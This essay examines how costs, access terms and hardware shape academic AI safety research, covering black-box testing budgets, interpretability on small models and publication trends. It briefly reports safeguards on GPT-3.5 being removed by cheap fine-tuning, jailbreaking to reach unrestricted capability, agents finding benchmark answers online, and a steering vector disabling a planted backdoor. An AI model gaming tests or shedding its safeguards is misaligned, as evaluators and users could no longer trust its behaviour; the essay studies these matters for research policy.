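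For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Princeton and Virginia Tech, paid to customise GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without seeing the model's weights. Removing its safeguards cost them less than $0.20.

These are the costs of single successes, and a publishable study needs many more queries. It might try 100 forbidden requests on five models, with twenty queries per request on each model, for a total of 10,000 queries. At 500 tokens in and 500 out per query, this would cost $240 at the prices of the leading models. Failed ideas, helper models and repeat runs could multiply that several times, but the total would still be less than the price of one second-hand RTX 3090 plus a conference trip. The main expense is the time of the student who designs the attack.

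Costs this low remove an obstacle for groups with little computing power, as the shortage explanation requires, but they also remove it for well-equipped groups, companies and linguists who want to ask a model 10,000 questions about grammar.

### Whether testing is still cheap

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of running all 198 questions at that score fell from about $59 to 8 cents.

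The cost of reaching a given score falls faster on some tests than on others. Roodman and Bye found that it fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on games and puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics, and that it fell fastest soon after a model first reached the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for two mathematics tests, which range from a factor of about 3 to 24 a year.

These falling prices help researchers who can use any reasonably good model, for instance to show that a type of safeguard fails. They help much less with questions about the newest model, because an older, cheaper one cannot stand in for it. Running the best available models has become more expensive even though the price per token has fallen, as *The Price of Progress* also found, because these models use more tokens per problem.

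Harder tests raise the cost. Running GPT-6 Astra through an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index cost $3,013 in September 2026, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. For Fable 5.2 on the October version, the output tokens alone cost $11,000 at list price. The input tokens add at least $5,660, even if they all qualified for the reduced rate. Part of the increase comes from the change of model. But GPT-6 Astra averaged $1.67 a task on the earlier version and $3.26 in a comparison that drew on newer tests of office and command-line work, published in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

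Other totals for agents range from affordable to very high:

- One agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in API fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).
- One run of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and a related test with images cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).
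- Testing one agent on PaperBench costs about $9,500, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Three runs for each of six models would therefore come to more than $150,000.

Most of these figures cover a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of how reliably an agent behaves. The same post estimates that repeating the Princeton project's runs eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It also argues that academic groups, government institutes and journalists are now limited by money more than by technical ability when they test frontier agents. It supports this with calculations, not a count of groups that gave up, and it promotes a format for sharing results that would reduce the problem. *Messier* (2026), which describes a shared collection of agent results that cost about $10,000 to extend, also predicts that longer tasks will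 widen the gap between rich and poor groups.

Testing on a small budget can also underestimate what a model can do. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied the number of tokens that agents could use. About 8% of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity tests needed at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimated how long a task could be, measured by the time it takes a person, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around four hours with 50 million.

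At the mix of prices assumed above, 2.5 million tokens cost $2.28 and 50 million cost $45.50. One of AISI's analyses included 78 cybersecurity tasks. Attempting each of them once would cost at most $177 with the smaller limit and about $3,550 with the larger one. A university group that could afford only the smaller limit would greatly underestimate what the model can do. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so the error grows as models improve. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

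Researchers can often get nearly the same ranking of models from a question benchmark with a hundredth of the computing or less. One group cut MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 chosen ones, with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks allow much smaller savings, a factor of 2 to 3.5 in the work that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reviews. Researchers can also save money by reusing old results. To compare ways of choosing a coding agent on a fixed testing budget, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) replayed 58,197 records from the Princeton project instead of paying for new runs.

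Safety researchers sometimes need to detect rare behaviour rather than produce a ranking or shortlist. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of every 1,000, a test with 100 attempts would miss it about nine times in ten. A researcher would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those attempts would cost $72 with short replies to single questions, at 2.4 cents each, and $27,300 with the agent runs in the worked example.

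Choosing models and settings carefully can save a lot of money. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 for one combination of model and agent software and $171 for another that scored two percentage points higher. They also found that giving a model more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. As of late 2026, testing models with questions and most jailbreaks is still cheap, but a reliable study of how frontier agents behave on long tasks can cost as much as a good server. If a shortage of resources drives the choice of topic, poorer groups should now be more common in question and jailbreak research than in studies of agents on long tasks.

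### Permission as a separate constraint

Paying for access to a model does not guarantee permission to test it. Developers' terms of use forbid many of the requests a safety researcher needs to make, and their monitoring systems can suspend accounts without distinguishing researchers from criminals. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of suspension or legal action discourages good-faith testing. They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules. They considered the companies' own access programmes a poor substitute because these had too little funding and independence and too narrow a range of participants. Companies often revise their terms, so these complaints from early 2024 may not all hold today.

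Some models are open only to approved users. Vonk explains that Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone but offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only through verification programmes. Researchers without approval can test how well Fable's safeguards work, but they would have to jailbreak it to find out what the model can do without them.

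Models also change or disappear during a study. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its code-writing model, three days' notice that it would close access. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that about 100 papers had relied on it. OpenAI then let researchers apply to keep using it. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an entry in a business directory, Anthropic now says that it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which gives researchers a year, enough time for one paper but too little for a doctorate.

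Even a model that stays available may become outdated or change without notice. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swapped models without changing the name or telling users, and that resellers could supply differently compressed versions of the same model. An academic who repeats an experiment a month later may therefore be testing a different model, and more computing power would not solve this.

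Universities add rules of their own. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between winning access to an AI model and having permission to use it. She examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer researchers AI models, credits or computing time, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine stated who could apply. Six did not state how long access would last, and seven gave no measure of whether recipients used it. Eight or nine, depending on which of two AI-assisted readings is used, did not make clear that a winner could start the intended work without further action by the university. This count includes unclear cases, and the two readings often disagreed on this point. Lavinda had expected many hidden institutional requirements but found only three.

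Lavinda also reports a case of her own. A programme had awarded her a 25-seat workspace for her team at a US university, whose policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether students could use the workspace with public scientific material and received an automatic ticket. She had no decision after 18 days, and the university had still not replied when the paper came out. This was a single request unconnected with safety research, so it shows that such a delay can happen but not how often it does. A request to use the same tool for jailbreaking would presumably raise more questions.

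The kind of computing support that groups receive may influence which models they study. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, classified 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 by the funding they acknowledged and by what they did with existing AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud or API credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to involve an open-weight model, and 4.1 points more likely to involve one available only through an API. They were not detectably more or less likely to use or modify a model at all. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or allocations on shared supercomputers were about one point more likely to use an open-weight model and about one point more likely to modify a model.

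The likely explanation is that a GPU can run any model its owner loads, while credits can be spent only on one company's platform. But researchers who already plan to study a commercial model are also the most likely to ask for credits, and the data cannot separate the two effects. The difference halves when Trišović and Sivaloganathan control for model size. Among papers with complete information on the authors' countries, it falls to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and the sample covers science in general.

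If the effect is real, a group that lacks GPUs and receives API credits is more likely to study commercial models from outside. That would help explain why black-box methods became common as groups moved into safety research, but not why they chose to study safety.

### How much a black-box test can establish

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside testing is too limited whatever the budget. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can sample a tiny fraction of possible behaviour and has little basis for predicting the rest. The auditor also cannot test the parts of a system separately, so a model may look safe because a filter in front of it blocks the test questions. Explanations of a model's behaviour based only on its outputs are often unreliable, and a list of failures does little to help the developer find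 their cause.

Casper and colleagues asked for two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors use the model's weights and internal activity to run stronger attacks, look for the causes of a behaviour and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. What they called outside-the-box access would give auditors the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results, which would help them decide where to look.

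Black-box testing still finds important failures. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised from its training data. In the Princeton project, agents used the wrong credit card to book flights, and in eight cases on one benchmark they found the test's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues could not see inside the commercial models, but they had a record of every action because they ran the software around the models. Testing from outside also covers the product as customers use it, including filters that a study of the weights alone would miss.

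The two positions conflict less than the title of Casper's paper suggests. One successful attack is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, and an outsider can run one for a few cents. Failed attacks, however many, don't prove that the safeguard is sound, because an attacker with more skill or a larger token budget might succeed. Black-box access is therefore often enough for a paper that reports a failure, but it gives much weaker support for certifying that a model is safe. Academic publishing rewards reports of failures, which may be part of the attraction for university groups.

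More compute would let these groups make more attempts on longer tasks, but it would not give them the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The developers would have to grant that access, either by choice or because a government required it.

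## Why interpretability research settled on small models

To study a model's internal workings, a university group usually has to run an open-weight model on its own GPUs. These need enough memory to hold the model, but the basic experiments involve very little training.

### What an experiment needs

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations. In probing, researchers record the activations for many texts and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the text from them, such as whether a sentence is true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of probing studies to 2016–2019, so some academics had the skills years before the safety turn.

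Researchers can also change the activations while the model is running. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF*, raising the values of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model output "lie" instead of "truth". In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that component probably carries the relevant information. They then repeat the test for other components.

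A single test takes little computation because the model only makes predictions, which needs a third as much computation per token as training. At the efficiency assumed earlier, four A100s would run a test of 1,000 prompts, each 100 tokens long, in 28 seconds on a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.4 seconds on a one-billion-parameter model.

The larger model also has more components to test. Llama 3 70B has 5,120 attention heads, which move information between tokens, while Pythia-1B has 128. Patching every head in turn would take about 40 hours for the larger model and under a minute for the smaller one. A student who then found a mistake in the prompts would need another 40 hours to rerun the larger experiment. Faster approximate methods exist, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes their reliability on frontier-scale models as an open question.

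Memory sets a harder limit than time. In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with a billion parameters needs 2 GB for its weights alone. The table compares three sizes with the hardware that could hold them. The H200, a successor to the H100, has 141 GB of memory, according to Together AI's *NVIDIA H200*.

| Parameters | Memory for weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
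| 1 billion | 2 GB | A laptop or any recent GPU |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | Two 80 GB A100s or four 48 GB A6000s |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 80 GB A100s or 15 H200s |

These are minimum figures, because the activations also need memory. The typical academic in the April 2024 survey had four GPUs. Four A6000s or A100s could hold the 70-billion-parameter model, but four RTX 3090s, with 96 GB in total, could not. A trillion-parameter model would need at least two eight-GPU servers working together, and many of the respondents' clusters could not run a job across several machines. Compressing the weights to one byte or half a byte per parameter reduces the memory needed but slightly changes the model under study.

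Academics with good hardware can do some interpretability research on 70-billion-parameter models. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained small add-on modules that help a model describe its own activations in words. Training one for a model of 70 to 72 billion parameters took 9 to 15 hours on three A100s. The experiments used about 180 to 220 GPU-hours in total, or roughly two days on four GPUs, plus about $300 in API fees. A lack of memory does not explain why a group with four A100s would study a model with only a billion parameters.

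### The models that researchers have studied

*NNsight and NDIF*, by a team based mainly at Northeastern University in Boston, examined the models used in earlier papers. It started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability and kept 184 that experimented on open-weight models of the standard transformer design. For each paper, it recorded the largest such model and that model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

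Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. More capable open-weight models were available by then. In 2019–2020, the median size of newly released open-weight models was 2.7 times that of the models in the papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times.

The trend is probably real, but the exact figures are less certain. The papers came from one survey's reference list, which is not a random sample of the field, and the team had to estimate missing MMLU scores, mostly for BERT-style models, from models of similar size. Even if academics are moving to larger models, the ratio can rise because companies are releasing larger ones too. The team suggests that engineering and infrastructure were part of the obstacle. This is plausible, but the team was building a service to remove that obstacle and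 did not ask the researchers why they had chosen their models.

Newer reviews also find a concentration on small models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers research on what language models know about syntax. In the review's database, BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The original BERT models had 110 million and 340 million parameters. The review attributes BERT's popularity to its early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions, and does not mention hardware. But syntax is a narrow topic with a long history, so these percentages should not be applied to safety research. *Not All Attention Is Equal* observes more broadly that much of the detailed work on models' mechanisms has used small and mid-sized models and narrow tasks.

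Some researchers give convenience as a reason for using small models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why models miscount letters, used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It lists their size as a limitation, explaining that it made the experiments more manageable but left open whether much larger systems behave the same way.

### A shared service for large models

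The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets academics examine large open-weight models without hosting them. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to set it up and said academia had nothing comparable.

A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free software library that works with PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. NNsight turns these instructions into a compact description of which activations to read and which to change. The researcher can run the experiment on a local machine or send it to NDIF, whose servers already have the model loaded. NDIF runs the experiment and returns only the requested results, so nobody has to move large amounts of activation data over the internet. Several people can use one copy of the model at the same time without affecting each other's work.

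This sharing saves both memory and time. In the team's tests, setting up a model on a dedicated machine took longer as the model grew, while NDIF needed almost no set-up time. Sending an experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, and remote execution was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. By 2021, Anthropic had built Garçon, an internal system for inspecting large models, but it required a separate copy of the model for each user.

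NDIF's hardware is modest for a national service. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in all. The H200 server has about 1,130 GB of memory, enough for Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF offers and which takes 810 GB at two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need 1,342 GB in that format, so the server could hold it only in a more compact one.

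NDIF's *The Fabric* states that access is free for researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. It recommends developing a method locally on a small model, then running the same code on a large one. If people follow this advice, small models will remain common even among those with access to a 405-billion-parameter model.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers and 1,200 members of its online community. The papers include work that used the NNsight library, which anyone can run on their own hardware, so the total does not show how many studies needed the shared GPUs or examined a large model. Repeating the 184-paper count for research done since the service opened would help test whether cost was the main obstacle. If it was, the groups that gained access should have moved to larger models.

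### Where the work becomes expensive

Many researchers want more from a model's activations than a probe can provide, because a probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is designed to split the activations into separate features without the researcher specifying them first. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models store more features than they have neurons by representing features in overlapping ways.

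The autoencoder is itself a small neural network. It takes a list of activations, x, and converts it into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, the Ws and bs are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets low values to zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty for each non-zero entry:

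‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features for each token but rebuild the activations less accurately. If the method works, each entry in f corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as references to a particular city.

Training a small autoencoder takes little computing power. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 for a 2-billion-parameter model in 17 hours on two GPUs, a little over one GPU-hour each. Those for a 9-billion-parameter model took about four GPU-hours each. But each run used only about 500 million tokens. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), a single autoencoder on one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 116 A100-hours, because it had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations and trained on 80 GB of text. The number of features and the amount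 of text can therefore affect training time more than the size of the model does.

Covering a whole model takes even more computing power. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the standard approach is to train one autoencoder for each layer, and large models have dozens of layers or more. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained autoencoders at three places in every layer of two open-weight Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, usually with several levels of sparsity.

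Their figures allow a rough estimate of the computing time for one part of the project. Eight of Google's older TPU v3 chips, which together were about as fast as the four A100s in the earlier examples, needed 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three places in each, so training one autoencoder at each of the 126 places would take about four months, not counting the other levels of sparsity or the work of collecting the activations.

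Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the whole project used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. By the rule of six, that is at least 6 × 10^22 operations, which would take four years on four A100s and is about five times what it took to pre-train Pythia-6.9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. For a group with four GPUs, a project on this scale is as far out of reach as pre-training a fairly large model.

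Checking the autoencoders also takes computing power and money. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used about 48 H100-hours to train its first set of autoencoders and 500 to 650 to evaluate that set, 12 more autoencoders and versions saved partway through training. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), researchers often pay for a commercial model to describe the features in words and score the descriptions, and these costs are a barrier, particularly for academics.

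Some of this computing may be unnecessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, a related tool that imitates the calculation inside a layer, and found that many of their features essentially duplicate individual neurons. Researchers can read neurons directly without training anything. The study itself took 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, not counting exploratory runs.

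Academics avoid most of the computing needed for training by downloading finished autoencoders. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used the Gemma Scope set for the 2-billion-parameter model and needed only 250 GPU-hours, less than three days on four A40s. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a second set covering every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The non-profit EleutherAI has also published autoencoders for its Pythia models.

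This dependence influences which models academics study. A group that wants autoencoders for a whole model will usually choose one that already has them. Gaps in the releases also affect the choice. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used released sets for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but reported no known public transcoders for the two larger models. A shortage of compute can thus lead a group to choose a small model even when its own GPUs could run a larger one.

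### The scientific case for small models

Small models also allow experiments that would be impractical on large ones at almost any university. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined whether separately trained models develop the same parts. It studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. EleutherAI has released versions of each size that started from different random numbers, along with copies saved during training. Trott used a 2022 Mac laptop to examine nine versions of each of four sizes at 16 points in training, for a total of 576 models.

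The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every version, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position in the network varied more, and in larger models they appeared earlier and became more specialised. With only one finished model, Trott could not have told which results were consistent across training runs and which were due to chance in a single run. No company has released nine separately trained versions of a frontier model with their training histories, and producing them would be enormously expensive.

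A LessWrong post, *the pea the mouse and the llm*, argues that small models are the field's first proper laboratory because researchers can sometimes trace everything that happens inside them. It accepts that some phenomena appear only at scale. A finding about a small model can still be useful, as a finding about mice can. But safety researchers usually want to know about large models, so they need some reason to think the finding applies there too.

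*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that findings from small models can carry over to larger ones. The team, from Brown University and ETH Zürich, learned a simple mathematical map between the activations of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and used it to move probes, autoencoders and steering vectors between them. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

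Probes trained on Pythia-70M worked on Pythia-160M with little loss of accuracy. Autoencoders moved to the larger model without further training performed worse than ones trained on it, but training that started from them took 30% to 50% less compute to reach high accuracy. Steering vectors for changing the language of a reply, moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, worked well for some languages and badly for others. The two models in each pair had similar designs and training data, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

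Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw a much stronger conclusion. They work at the AI company Martian and want governments to make frontier developers release small models derived from their large ones, arguing that safety methods transfer reliably from one to the other. In one of the studies they cite, a steering vector from a model with half a billion parameters disabled a planted backdoor in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. In another, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked on one with 8 billion. Both sets of experiments cost less than $80 in GPU time. These results are encouraging, but the largest gap in size they cover is eightfold, while the proposal would allow a gap of 200 times, with the small model having as little as 0.5% of the large one's parameters.

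Results on larger models are more mixed. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to read a model's preferences from its activations, then used the probe's direction to steer the model's choices. Both steps worked on Gemma 3 27B. On Qwen 3.5 with 122 billion parameters, the probe was still accurate, but steering had about one-fifteenth of the effect. Trying six layers and stronger steering did not restore it. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of options, and the larger model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and may explain the failure better than the model's size does.

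Venkatesh (2026) also found in *Architecture, Not Scale* that design can matter more than size. He compared circuits, groups of components that together perform one task, in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Circuits were more concentrated and stable in models with grouped query attention, a memory-saving design, than in models of comparable size without it. This suggests that large models are not necessarily harder to study. Within the Qwen2.5 family, however, the circuit for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size, collapsing into a single bottleneck. A researcher who studied only models below that size would have described the wrong mechanism for the larger ones.

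Methods for reading information from a model seem to carry over from small models to large ones better than methods for controlling its behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which the same probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 on one with 27 billion and 0.916 on one with 70 billion, where 1 is a perfect score. An academic who only wanted to read information from a model would gain little from using the largest one. But these studies cover only a few methods and model families, and outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading commercial models. Very small models are a greater worry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, warns that the heavily studied GPT-2 Small may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models trained on more data.

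### Companies study small models too

Researchers at companies with plenty of compute also regularly work on small models, which suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's 2022 research on superposition used toy networks far smaller than a chatbot. Lieberum and colleagues had Google's hardware, yet they covered every layer only for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter one.

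The Google example is ambiguous. A full set of autoencoders for the largest model would have taken much more compute, so even a rich company may have been economizing. Google could also publish useful tools only for models with public weights, and these are probably much smaller than its frontier systems. Lieberum and colleagues mention several autoencoder studies by other teams that academics could not build on because they used proprietary models.

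Company researchers can develop a method on a small model and then try it on a frontier one, while most academics have to stop at the largest open-weight model they can run. A shortage of computing power explains that limit well, but it explains less well why much smaller models are popular, since they are also quicker to work with and easier to control.

The upper limit on model size may become more important. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain that they have moved towards problems where they can measure practical progress, partly because more capable models let them study new questions. They ask academics to join them. Groups that do will have less use for GPT-2 Small and will more often need the largest models their GPUs can hold.

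## What publication records show

Publication records cover far more researchers than the surveys do, and they begin well before the shift towards safety research. They show what people published but not why they chose those topics.

Besiroglu and colleagues used a list of about 650 notable machine learning models to measure how far universities had fallen behind in large-scale training. They counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, company teams working without academics built around 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters in that year's data, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

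The result depends on which models count as notable. Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only because many people used them, since companies can reach customers more easily. This probably made the universities' share look larger. Universities may have trained at least as many large models as before, but made up a smaller share because companies trained many more.

### Counting words about compute

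The same team asked whether academics had become rarer in research topics that need a lot of compute. They could not look up how much compute each of a million papers used, so they counted words associated with heavy use. To choose the words, they took the abstracts of papers that presented models trained with at least 10^19 operations, found the most common words, and kept the ones they expected to accompany large-scale computing. The final list includes "GPU", "distributed computing" and "trillion", but also more general words such as "size", "memory", "days" and "budget".

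They applied the list to the 25 largest subfields of machine learning in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, which together had about 1.2 million publications. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of these words in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of its papers that had only academic authors. The fall was 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modelling. On average, use of the words grew by 33.0% in company abstracts and by 17.8% in academic ones.

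This method measures vocabulary, which is only loosely connected with computing. "Memory" can refer to what a model remembers, and "days" to the length of a medical trial. The list also contains "GPT", so an academic who tested GPT-4 from a laptop would count as having written about compute. This problem can hardly have mattered before 2022, but it would make the method misleading during the safety turn, when thousands of cheap studies named the model they tested. Besiroglu and colleagues did check that the pattern survived reasonable changes to the list.

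A more basic difficulty is that the academic-only share of a topic can fall because professors leave the topic, because companies enter it, or because professors stay but write papers with company co-authors. Only the first would be the kind of shift the shortage explanation describes, and the word counts cannot distinguish it from the other two.

The growth in papers on BERT, described earlier, comes closer to showing what academics did instead. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the NeurIPS papers of 2018 to 2022 for BERT and two of its variants, then read the matches. They counted papers that altered BERT or examined how it worked, but not those that only compared their own model with it. By 2021 there were 65 such papers, around 3% of the conference's papers. However, the count includes papers with authors from companies, and most of the examples the team gives are about improving or adapting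 BERT.

Research that needs a lot of computing power may also tie academics more closely to companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) identified 642 papers with high computing demand, 512 of them academic, and found that they cited proportionally less academic work than other papers did.

### A forecast of less academic scrutiny

If a shortage of compute pushed academics into testing models, academic testing should have increased as the shortage grew. Besiroglu and colleagues predicted that it would decrease because, they argued, companies have commercial reasons to keep models, data and code to themselves, and outsiders cannot examine what they cannot obtain. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, about 81% of all-academic teams had released their code. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the rate was 32 percentage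 points lower for all-company teams. They saw less academic scrutiny as a loss because they considered professors well suited to it, especially those with tenure, who can criticise a company's product more freely than its employees can.

Later counts contradict the forecast, at least on the volume of research. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranked institutions by how many language model papers they published at 77 computer science conferences. Google was first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also prominent in the early years. By 2024, Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2024)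 found a similar change in 16,979 papers on the preprint server arXiv. Companies' share of the papers fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less.

Academics also publish most of the research on safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found 795 on safety and reliability from six leading US universities and 383 from five AI companies. Including more universities would have widened the academic lead.

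The forecast probably failed because companies gave outsiders more access to their models than Besiroglu and colleagues had expected. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the conference papers that Hao and colleagues examined, followed by OpenAI's GPT models. Besiroglu and colleagues had expected academics to work increasingly with models that companies had released, but they underestimated how much testing this would allow.

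They may still be right about influence. In the data collected by Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. None of these studies measures the academic share of safety papers from year to year, so that share could have fallen while the number of papers rose.

### Whether safety papers use less computing power

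The shortage explanation would be much stronger if safety research clearly needed less computing power than the alternatives. The study by Hao and colleagues is the most direct test because it compares the number of GPUs used for different kinds of paper. The median accepted paper used four, as many as the typical respondent to the April 2024 hardware survey had. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more.

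Only papers on pre-training reported significantly more GPUs than the rest. Security papers had a lower median, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues divided the work into three stages, of which pre-training was the smallest, with 13.3% of the papers. Another 36.1% dealt with training after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, and 48.7% with the use of finished models. A group with four GPUs could therefore contribute to about 85% of the field without using more hardware than its competitors. It could work on translation, reasoning or better methods of fine-tuning as easily as on jailbreaking, so a shortage of compute would not explain why it chose safety.

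The test has little power to detect a moderate difference, though. Hao and colleagues had a language model assign each paper to a single field based on its title and abstract. Natural language processing received 86.4% of the papers and computer vision 5.7%, which leaves about 8% for all other fields, including security, explainable AI and data mining. If one in six of those papers gave a GPU count, as in the whole collection, only about 80 had usable figures. The categories also match AI safety poorly. The security category covers threat detection and privacy as well as attacks on models, while many papers on jailbreaking or bias were probably classed as natural language processing.

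The GPU counts are not very accurate either. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors about 312 papers and got GPU counts for 288. Two researchers found the number in the text of only 172 papers, and the language model used for the main study found it in 116. The team could compare the published number with the surveyed one for 140 papers. The authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these cases, often for experiments they left out, and fewer in 15%.

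Language research papers now report the GPUs they used more often. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The share that stated both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Among these papers, the median combined peak speed of the GPUs rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the rated speed of four A100s.

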